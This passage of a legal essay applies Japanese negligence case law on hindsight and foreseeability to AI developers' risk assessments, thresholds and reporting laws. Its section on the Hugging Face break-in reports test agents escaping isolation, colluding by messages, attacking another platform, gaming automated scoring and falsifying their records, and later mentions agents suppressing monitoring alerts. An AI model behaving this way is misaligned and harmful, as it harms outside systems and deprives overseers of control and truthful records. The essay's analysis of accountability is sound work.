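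De Bernardinis could have foreseen that people who heard a senior official deny any danger would stay in their homes, in a region where a strong earthquake was always possible. The higher courts did not require him to have foreseen when an earthquake would come.

The result is easier to defend than the original verdict. Any seismologist could have told De Bernardinis before the earthquake that his statement was wrong, since small shocks do not make a large one impossible. Boschi's remark that a large earthquake was unlikely looks careless mainly to someone who knows that one followed.

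### How the Japanese courts guarded against hindsight

The judges in the JR West and TEPCO cases could not forget the disasters, but they relied heavily on evidence from people who had not known the disasters would happen.

Much of this evidence was in documents written at the time. JR West's 1996 meeting papers mentioned the Hakodate derailment. After the Amagasaki accident, that mention looked like a warning, but the Kobe judges considered how it would have looked to someone at the meeting. The TEPCO judges similarly relied on emails and meeting notes.

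Documents protect against hindsight bias less than they appear to, because investigators choose them after the disaster. After a tsunami, they search for every memo about tsunamis and ignore the memos about fires or plane crashes that never happened. To judge fairly how a company treated one warning, a court would also need to know how many equally serious warnings the company received and what it did about the others.

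Other companies' practice shows how they treated a risk before the accident, much like the planning hearing in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment. Other railways had left similar curves unprotected, which helps the defence. Such evidence can also help the prosecution. The operator of the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant fitted waterproof doors and barriers before 2011, so its concern was not a product of hindsight. But companies often copy one another or wait for the same regulator, and in those cases inaction by many companies is little stronger as evidence than inaction by one.

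The strongest safeguard against hindsight bias was that the prosecution had to prove the defendants should have taken a specific measure. After the derailment, everyone knew which curve needed an automatic train stop, but the prosecution had to show how JR West's presidents could have identified that curve beforehand. The Tokyo High Court considered a sea wall designed for the tsunami that TEPCO's contractor had calculated, not for the one that came. Such questions still require judgment, but they make it harder to convict on a vague feeling that the disaster was bound to happen.

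Limits that a company set in advance are also useful. In the Kazu I case, the judges could compare that morning's forecast with the company's own limits for wind and waves, much as the American judges could compare a search with earlier cases.

### When caution about hindsight goes too far

A court that worries about hindsight may discount warnings given before the disaster. The 15.7-metre calculation dates from almost three years before the tsunami, the government assessment behind it is older, and both were alarming even without hindsight.

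The experiments measure average differences between groups, so they cannot show whether a particular judge who calls a disaster foreseeable is biased or mistaken. In the drawbridge experiment, a quarter of the students at the planning hearing wanted the operator before any flood had happened. Those students would presumably also have held the city liable after a flood, without any hindsight bias.

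Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility of the opposite error, a foresight bias in which people underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. TEPCO's engineers may have done this in 2002, when they cited the lack of any recorded tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. A court that judges conduct by the outlook of the time may adopt the same error.

Overcorrecting for hindsight bias could explain why the TEPCO judges gave so little weight to surveys of specialists from before the disaster, but nothing in the judgments proves that they did overcorrect. The civil courts also knew the outcome and still disagreed with one another about the same warning, so hindsight cannot be the main explanation for their differences.

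One way to test for both errors is to imagine an inspector reading TEPCO's files in February 2011. The inspector might well not have closed the plant, but would very probably have objected that the company had kept the calculation from its regulator for almost three years. Justice Kusano's criticism of TEPCO would therefore stand even if the tsunami had not happened, as would the criticism of De Bernardinis without the earthquake, but the case for a shutdown is much less certain.

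### What one disaster shows about a 1 per cent estimate

A disaster does not prove that those who called it unlikely were wrong, though it is tempting to think so afterwards. Events with a 1 per cent chance happen about once in every hundred opportunities. Fischhoff notes that there is no unequivocal way to assign a probability to a unique event, so a low estimate is hard to prove wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how much an accident should change an observer's mind. Suppose a company's engineers put the chance of an accident during a plant's lifetime at 1 per cent, and an outside expert puts it at 2 per cent. An observer is 90 per cent confident that the engineers are right and 10 per cent confident that the expert is. If the accident happens, the observer multiplies the confidence in each estimate by the estimate itself, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the engineers and 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 for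 the expert. The observer's confidence in the engineers should therefore fall to 0.009 ÷ 0.011, or about 82 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for more pessimistic experts.

| Expert's estimate | Confidence in the engineers beforehand | After an accident | After a lifetime without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 47% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 15% | 95% |

An accident does little to show whether an estimate of 1 per cent or 2 per cent was more accurate. It is much stronger evidence if someone had a credible case for a far higher figure. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for not considering systematically whether an outcome is evidence about the earlier probability or the quality of the decision, and the last row of the table supports that criticism. The accident can help to show whose estimate was closer to the truth, but the defendant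 did not have that evidence when making the decision, so a court also has to decide whether the defendant's estimate was reasonable at the time.

A longer record would be much more informative than a single accident. If a hundred plants each have an independent 1 per cent chance of an accident, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one accident will occur, and prosecutors will investigate the plant where it does. Considered alone, that accident is ten times as probable with a 10 per cent risk as with a 1 per cent risk. But if the other 99 plants had no accident, the full record is more than a thousand times as probable with a 1 per cent risk at every plant as with a 10 per cent risk at every plant.

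TEPCO estimated that a tsunami above 10 metres would occur once in 10,000 to 100,000 years, an annual probability far below 1 per cent. If the true rate were once in 1,000 years, such a tsunami would be ten to a hundred times as probable in any given year. The disaster of 11 March 2011 was therefore evidence that the estimate had been too low, but that evidence did not exist beforehand.

Even a correct estimate of 1 per cent is not enough to decide whether someone was negligent, because that also depends on the possible damage and the cost of preventing it. In the drawbridge experiment, a 1 per cent risk of a $1 million flood would have justified spending only $10,000 a year, far less than the operator cost. If the flood could have caused $100 million of damage, the same risk would have justified spending up to $1 million a year, and the city would have been wrong not to hire the operator.

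## Whether AI developers' risk assessments would make a catastrophe foreseeable

TEPCO told its regulator about the 15.7-metre tsunami calculation four days before the disaster. Leading AI developers publish assessments of how dangerous their models are, often on the day of release. If one of these models caused deaths in Japan and prosecutors charged an executive of the developer with professional negligence, the published assessment would make it much easier to prove that the company knew of a danger. It would help less in proving that the executive should have taken a particular step, and the TEPCO prosecution failed largely because it could not prove that.

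### What the developers publish

Developers set capability thresholds in advance, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt, and test each new model against them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), the company treats this model as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known kinds of weapon. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds. It released Opus 5.5 with the extra biological safeguards it already used on some other models.

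In tests without the safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards). It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In May it had rated this risk "very low" for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

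On 9 November Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher weapons threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

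OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company added stricter isolation and more monitoring. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, at first to a group of testers.

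The developers mostly state their confidence in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". If it did exist, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that other protections would prevent a catastrophe.

A court would have trouble comparing these phrases with a tsunami forecast. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance of hidden misalignment that the other protections would not contain is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. If the phrases mean 10 and 55 per cent, it is 0.1 × 0.45, or 4.5 per cent. Both readings are fair, but the second gives a risk more than five times as high. Anthropic also lists ways it may be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

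### What event, and which model

To be convicted, the JR West presidents had to have been able to foresee a derailment. For Opus 5.5, the equivalent event would be someone getting past the safeguards and obtaining real help with a weapon. For Astra, it would be a break-in to a system that lives depend on, such as a hospital's. Being able to foresee a break-in somewhere would not be enough, because most break-ins kill nobody.

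Misalignment is harder to fit into this scheme. A prosecutor who alleged only that an executive could foresee a model "going wrong" would repeat the argument that speeding trains derail, which the Supreme Court rejected. The prosecutor would need to describe a specific way the model could cause deaths and a precaution that would have prevented it.

A case about weapons would also involve someone who meant to kill, which none of the Japanese cases did. The executive could argue that the murderer caused the deaths. That argument is not strong, because the safeguards are there to stop people with bad intentions. In the Morinaga case, the dairy's production chief was convicted despite the wholesaler's fraud, though fraud is very different from murder.

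The JR West prosecution failed because nobody had picked out the curve at Amagasaki from more than 2,000 others. Prosecutors of an AI developer's executives would do much better on this point, because a system card concerns one named model. An Anthropic executive might answer that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the weapons tests, so it added little to the existing danger. But a developer has only a few leading models to safeguard, so its executives are closer to the hotel managers, who had one building to make safe, than to the railway presidents.

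### The developer's own warning

The TEPCO judges required positive evidence before accepting that a warning showed a realistic possibility of disaster, and they also considered whether responsible bodies had acted on the warning. Tests of the AI model itself are positive evidence, more like the infected patients in the Green Cross case than a stretch of sea with no recorded tsunami earthquake. But these tests measure what the model can do, and prosecutors would also have to show a real prospect that somebody would use it to kill.

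A defence lawyer would point out that a careful company may "treat" a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out. The TEPCO judges discounted the 2002 assessment partly because the earthquake panel had included the sea off Fukushima for the same reason. This argument would be weaker for OpenAI, which wrote that Astra meets the threshold.

Outside confirmation of developers' risk assessments is incomplete. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to test Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). It studied whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

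This gap would have helped TEPCO's executives more than an AI developer's. TEPCO's executives were judging someone else's forecast, so it mattered that the regulator and other power companies had also hesitated. An AI executive would be disputing tests that their own company had designed, run and published. Green Cross was in a similar position to the AI developer, because its own documents had described the danger.

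The same document would also help the defence. Anthropic's reasoned conclusion that the risk is low is evidence that somebody considered the danger and thought the safeguards adequate, though judges would have to decide whether that was reasonable at the time. A complete, dated document protects the defendant against hindsight, as does a record of later changes. OpenAI (2026) keeps such a record for Astra's system card, and in the entry for 22 September it reported updating some of the alignment evaluations.

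Prosecutors would still need to connect the document to a particular person, which was difficult with TEPCO's chairman. An AI company's chief executive could hardly deny having access to a public summary. But Anthropic's Risk Report has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone, and an executive who had read only the summary might say, as the JR West presidents did, that such details reached only subordinates.

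### Thresholds that move

Capability thresholds closely resemble the wind and wave limits that the Kazu I's owner ignored. One difference is that a transport bureau could have corrected those limits, whereas AI developers write their own thresholds and sometimes change them.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for making its higher weapons threshold harder to reach. The earlier description covered a model that could significantly help people trying to make new weapons. The revised one covers only a model that could stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic's policy document called this change a revision, but the system card called it a clarification.

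Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the revised threshold, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have been enough to cross the threshold as previously described.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to change the definition, since a company learns more about a danger as it studies it. A court would want the people who approved the change to explain it. Whatever they said, the remark about well-resourced attackers would probably matter more than which side of the threshold Anthropic had put the model on, because foreseeability depends on what the company knew, and that was the same under either definition.

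### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The tests used AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but hundreds of them reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

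The damage was small. The intruders reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models and applications.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scoring. Some agents also falsified their own records, and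 METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while Hugging Face thought they wanted the test answers. This disagreement would hardly matter in a negligence case as long as the precaution the defendant allegedly failed to take was better isolation, just as the identity of the poison did not matter at Minamata.

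It is less clear how far anyone could have foreseen the break-in. METR found that the agents had together done things that none could have done alone, and a researcher who had only watched single agents might not have expected that. But agents had escaped from tests before. The Decoder reported that by late July, Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. A court following the Kazu I judgment would ask whether OpenAI's managers could have foreseen agents escaping and doing damage, and would not require them to have foreseen the message board.

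The question is much easier for any later accident. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of states told OpenAI in August that its failure to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm". The letter was less specific than the fire authorities' warnings to the Hotel New Japan, and attorneys general are not technical experts, but no OpenAI executive could now call an escape unheard of.

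### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California filed a civil suit against the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm over the break-in. No executive is a defendant. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It is seeking a court order to change how OpenAI operates, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it experiments with models, and that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations'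 resources.

These allegations come closer to concrete foreseeability than the general knowledge on which the JR West prosecution relied. They concern one company's tests in one environment, and they imply a precaution that would cost far less than closing a power station. But a criminal case would depend heavily on whether the signs were "ignored" or "missed". Somebody who saw them and carried on would be the natural defendant, but if nobody saw them, prosecutors would have to find whoever should have arranged better monitoring. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it, which supports "missed".

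Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This resembles the defence that worked for the JR West presidents, but in their case the other railways' inaction suggested that the danger was hard to see. If every major laboratory has identified the problem with AI agents, it was not hard to see, which weakens OpenAI's defence.

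The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. An executive at another company who relied on the public record would therefore have known of at most about a third of them.

Under Article 211, a court would have to decide whether a particular person could have foreseen particular deaths. A California judge will not have to decide this, so even a complete victory for the state would be weak evidence of how a criminal court would treat OpenAI's managers.

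### An executive who warned about AI in general

In a hypothetical case, the head of an AI company signs a public letter warning that AI could kill most of humanity, and tells an interviewer that the chance is about 10 per cent. Three years later, agents running on one of the company's models damage the controls of an electricity grid, and forty people die in the blackout. Nobody had warned the company about this model or about power grids.

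Prosecutors would say that someone who thought AI so dangerous should have stopped building it. The argument has some moral force, because a person who sincerely believes there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and carries on seems worse than one who never thought about it. But the letter covers every model from every company over an unlimited period, so the executive could not have told from it what order to give, or when. The only response as broad as the warning would be to stop the whole business, and the TEPCO judges required much firmer evidence for a smaller step.

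The verdict should be an acquittal. Fujiki's sense-of-unease theory might lead to a conviction, but it would also let prosecutors charge every AI executive who had spoken frankly about the risks, while those who had kept quiet could not be charged. California also quotes OpenAI's general warnings as evidence against the company, which has been talking about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings would be weak evidence without the state's specific allegations about the July tests.

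### A model over the threshold

In the second case, tests show that a new model can help people make a known kind of chemical weapon, which puts it over the threshold at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. The staff therefore build a filter that stops 99 per cent of serious attempts to get such help. They expect 20 serious attempts a year and think 5 per cent of those that get through would end in a fatal attack.

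Each attempt then has a 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 per cent, chance of killing people. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one fatal attack in a year is 1 − 0.9995²⁰, or about 1 per cent. The staff have also tested a second filter, which stops 90 per cent of what the first one misses but wrongly refuses one in 200 harmless chemistry questions. The executive in charge of the release reads their report and leaves out the second filter because customers would complain. Eight months later, someone gets past the first filter and kills fifty people.

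| Protection | Share of attempts stopped | Chance of a fatal attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First filter, if it works less well than the tests suggest | 90% | 9.5% |
| First filter, as tested | 99% | 1.0% |
| Both filters | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The executive could foresee the attack in the way Japanese courts require. The report named the model, the danger and the route by which it could cause deaths. The estimated risk was about five times the yearly chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and the remedy's drawback was that it would irritate some chemists. The number of attempts was a guess, and the defence would say the same of the other figures. But the table shows that the danger could easily have been much greater than estimated, and the company's own staff had recommended treating it as real.

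Causation is harder to prove. If the second filter stops nine-tenths of what the first one misses, there is a one-in-ten chance that it would have missed this attacker too, and a careful judge could call that reasonable doubt. In the Fukushima case, nobody could test a wall that TEPCO had not built against the tsunami of 11 March 2011, but in an AI case, investigators with the company's records could run the attacker's requests through the second filter. If it blocked them every time, the doubt would largely disappear.

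On those facts a court should convict. It should probably acquit if the second filter had not existed and prosecutors argued instead that the company should never have released the model. Withholding a new product is a lighter measure than closing a power station that people already depend on, so the prosecution would need less evidence than in the TEPCO case. But an executive who followed the company's policy and used every safeguard its staff knew how to build would have a good defense against a charge of carelessness.

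### An incident that someone ignored

The third company tests agents that look for security flaws. In March some of the agents escape from the test environment and enter the computers of a software firm and a small clinic. Nobody is hurt. The head of security describes both intrusions in writing to the research director and recommends cutting the test environment off from the internet before the next round, which would take two weeks. The research director replies that the work can wait until the summer. In May agents escape from the same environment in the same way and shut down a hospital's network, and three patients die before the staff can restore it.

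This is the strongest case of the three, and the research director should be convicted. The director had read a written warning about the same environment the agents escaped from again, and a two-week delay is a small burden. It would not matter that the agents entered a different building's computers the second time, or that nobody could explain why they did it.

The clinic intrusion matters a great deal because it clearly showed that the agents could reach systems on which patients depend. If they had entered only the software firm, the director could say that such intrusions lead to stolen data and embarrassment, and that nothing in the report pointed to deaths. California makes a comparable allegation that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

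The director might add that nobody had died in March. One harmless escape is weak evidence that the next will kill, but the director's argument weakens as escapes recur. If each escape had a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone, the chance that at least one of eighty would do so is 33 per cent. TEPCO's engineers had to reason from three earthquakes in 400 years. A company that loses control of its agents dozens of times in its own tests has a much better record of how often this happens, and less excuse for ignoring it.

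The company's chief executive, who never saw the report, would probably be acquitted. The chief executive could fairly rely on the research director unless there was a specific reason for distrust, such as the inspectors' findings in the Karuizawa case.

### Whether candour invites prosecution

In two of these three cases, the best evidence against the executive is a report by the company's own staff. A cautious lawyer might conclude that staff should write down less, or at least publish less.

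California's lawsuit gives that lawyer some evidence. Boone reported that the attorney general cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The attorney general also cited research the company published a month later, which showed that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers will have noticed that what they disclose can be used against them. METR's investigators raised a concern about this effect in a footnote. They wrote that the danger of discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report, but they stood by their conclusions.

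Silence would not have protected OpenAI, however, because much of the complaint is about what it did not disclose. The state accuses it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of refusing to give investigators full details of the incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A company that publishes little gives a prosecutor less to quote at first, but it is more likely to be accused of hiding something.

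Keeping a report private also does not keep it out of court. TEPCO never published the 15.7-metre calculation before the accident, but it became the centre of the criminal trial. In the second and third cases above, prosecutors would rely on unpublished internal reports. The legal danger comes from knowing about a risk and doing too little about it, and publishing the report adds little to that danger.

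This answer does not solve the problem, because a company can avoid learning of a risk by not running the tests. Maeda replies that a court could well convict a nuclear operator for running no simulations at all. That reply works better for AI than it did for railways, because the railways had all neglected the same calculation, whereas the leading AI developers all test their models for dangerous abilities. If one of them stopped, it would fall below the standard of an ordinary developer. A small company outside that group could more easily claim ignorance.

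Publication can also help an executive directly, as Justice Kusano's duty to report suggests. An executive who has plainly told regulators and the public what a model can do and which weaknesses remain has at least given them a chance to object. That would not excuse omitting the second filter, but it would make it much harder to portray the executive as having concealed a danger.

A developer worried about prosecution is more likely to make its risk reports less precise than to stop publishing them. It could replace "1 per cent a year" with "unlikely", or describe a threshold in terms that its models will not meet for some time. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI chose their wording for this reason, and a company may have no reliable number to give. But vague wording makes a report less useful to the people it is meant to warn. It would also protect an executive less than a lawyer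 might hope, because prosecutors could ask the staff who wrote the report what they meant by "unlikely".

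## What the law could require of AI executives before a catastrophe

Even if an AI catastrophe was foreseeable, a Japanese prosecutor would have to name the step the executive should have taken. The TEPCO prosecution failed partly because the only step still at issue was stopping the reactors. An AI developer has more options, and most of them cost much less than closing a power station.

### From an extra safeguard to the end of training

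The table lists five measures, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. No Japanese court has ruled on any of them, so the last column is an inference from how courts weighed burdens against warnings in other cases.

| Measure | Main cost | Warning a court would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Add a safeguard | Some harmless requests refused | A credible test showing how the model could cause deaths, even if the chance is small |
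| Delay release | Lost sales and a lost lead over competitors | Worrying results that more testing or repair could resolve |
| Restrict access | Most potential customers | Evidence that the model gives dangerous help and that its safeguards often fail |
| Withdraw a model already in use | Disruption for people who rely on it | Strong evidence of a realistic possibility of deaths, such as an earlier incident |
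| Stop training | The company's future products | Strong evidence that no smaller step would prevent deaths |

The order can change with the details. A two-week delay may be less of a burden than a filter that annoys thousands of chemists, but an indefinite delay amounts to cancelling the product. Developers already use the first three measures. Anthropic's executives, for instance, could hardly call restricted access impracticable after restricting access to Mythos 5.2.

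Withdrawing a model works only if the developer still controls it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy. The executive's last chance to prevent harm is then before release, and a court should expect more care at that stage because nobody can undo the decision.

A duty to stop training would be the hardest to establish. General warnings about AI would not be enough, for the same reason that they would not be enough to convict the executive who signed the public letter. Even if agents kept escaping from a company's tests, a judge would first ask why cutting the test environment off from the internet was not enough. Prosecutors would do best to allege the cheapest measure that would have prevented the catastrophe, and to keep the more expensive ones as alternatives.

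### Whether society needs the model

The Tokyo High Court required strong evidence for a shutdown partly because TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity. An AI developer has contracts with its customers but no comparable duty to the public. Nobody depends on a new model before its release, and most customers could later return to an older version or switch to a competitor.

The argument is stronger when a developer has to withdraw a model that a hospital uses every day, or one that companies are using to find and repair security flaws, because sudden withdrawal could also endanger people. But a developer can often keep a safer version running or withdraw the model in stages, so a court need not assume that the only options were to withdraw it at once or leave it unchanged.

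An executive might also argue that a less careful competitor would have released something similar. This is a poor excuse for carelessness, since every company in the industry could use it. But if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards was already available, that does matter to causation, because the attacker might have used that model instead. The developer's lost profits should count for little, since the High Court gave no weight to TEPCO's.

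### What developers must report

Punishing executives for failing to report a danger, as Justice Kusano suggested in the TEPCO case, would avoid much of this weighing. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws with reporting requirements for AI developers.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework that sets out their capability thresholds and safeguards, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

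SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

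These summaries are the closest equivalent to TEPCO's 15.7-metre calculation, but a developer on the quarterly schedule could not withhold one for years, as TEPCO did with its calculation. However, the duty covers only assessments the company has made.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A harmless escape counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators left out many near misses, which would be a regulator's best warning.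 In the hypothetical case of the research director, the company might not have had to report the March break-in at the clinic, because nobody was hurt.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours for most reports. It also requires the agreement of the state office that receives the internal-risk summaries for any schedule other than quarterly. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not.

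The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Developers that sign it agree to file a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit the breach category better than it fits the American definitions, but the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market and may not cover one still in testing.

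| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
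| Kind of penalty | Civil | Civil | Administrative fine |
| Power of the body receiving reports to halt a model | None | None on safety grounds | European Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |

None of these penalties is criminal, and all fall on the company. California's maximum penalty is no more than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's was once ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states also require smaller developers of such models to report incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large ones. Individuals can still be sued under other civil laws. Action News Jax reported that Florida's suit against OpenAI also names its chief executive, Sam Altman, and accuses the company of concealing serious risks.

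Both American laws also penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives capability thresholds some legal force. But a company can loosen its thresholds if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Disputes about what a framework requires have already begun. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a new model, and OpenAI denied the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

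### Whether a report could stop a model

Kusano's theory depended on a minister having the power to act on TEPCO's report. California's Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it on, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model. The attorney general would have to ask a judge for an order under some other law, as in California's suit against OpenAI.

New York forbids a large developer to operate a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement falls short of a licence because the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts rather than dangers, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

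A prosecutor who blamed deaths on an executive's silence would therefore have the best chance of proving causation in Europe, where the Commission could have had the model withdrawn. The prosecutor would still have to show that officials would have acted in time. Causation would be harder to prove in Japan, whose 2025 law on AI relies on cooperation and guidance. That law has no penalties and grants nothing like the minister's power over power stations, so even if an executive sent the government a worrying test result, no official could order a halt under it.

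The simplest solution is to make failure to report an offence in itself. The prosecution would then have to prove that the executive knew of the result and did not report it, without having to show what a regulator might have done. The penalty would have to be smaller than for causing deaths, because the court would not have found that the failure to report caused any.

### A 1 per cent risk of mass death under three tests

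Prosecutors outside Japan would face different tests of fault. For gross negligence manslaughter in England, they must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused a death. They must also prove that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death, and the jury must find the conduct bad enough to be criminal. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

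The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, treats a reckless killing as manslaughter. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The code's lesser offence of negligent homicide covers people who should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

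Suppose a developer's staff estimate a 1 per cent chance that, within a year of release, agents running on a new model will disable a region's hospital systems and kill about 1,000 people. A month's work on monitoring would reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent. The chief executive reads the estimate and releases the model at once, and the disaster happens.

The expected number of deaths was 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, and the month's delay would have reduced it to 1. If ten million people depend on those hospitals, however, each person's risk was one in a million. The defence would emphasise the individual risk and the prosecution the expected deaths. Both figures are correct, but the expected number of deaths is the better guide to whether the delay would have been worthwhile, because the executive made one decision for everybody.

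A Japanese court should convict, for much the same reasons as in the case of the omitted second filter.

An English jury would have more trouble with the word "serious", because the courts have set no minimum probability. They have said that a mere possibility of death is not enough. A tested estimate of 1 per cent is more than a mere possibility, and the number of potential victims should help the prosecution. The risk was obvious to someone who had read the report. A conviction seems possible but far from certain.

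Recklessness fits the case best, since the executive knew of the risk and took it anyway. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a case about a fatal collision between skiers, Colorado's Supreme Court held that a risk of death could be substantial even if the chance of death was well below 50 per cent. The one per cent risk here is much lower, but the executive had no good reason to refuse a month's delay.

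| | Japan | England | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive read the estimate and refused the delay | Conviction likely | Uncertain | Manslaughter likely |
| Executive never ordered the tests | Conviction possible if an ordinary developer would have tested | Acquittal likely | Not reckless, but perhaps negligent homicide |
| The only remedy was never to release the model | Uncertain | Acquittal more likely | Depends on the model's benefits |

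*R v Rose* (2017) shows how English law would treat an executive who ordered no tests. An optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, and the boy later died of a condition that the examination would probably have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed the optometrist's conviction because the risk of death would have become obvious only through a proper examination. The ruling protects defendants who were unaware of a risk even more than the Japanese rulings do.

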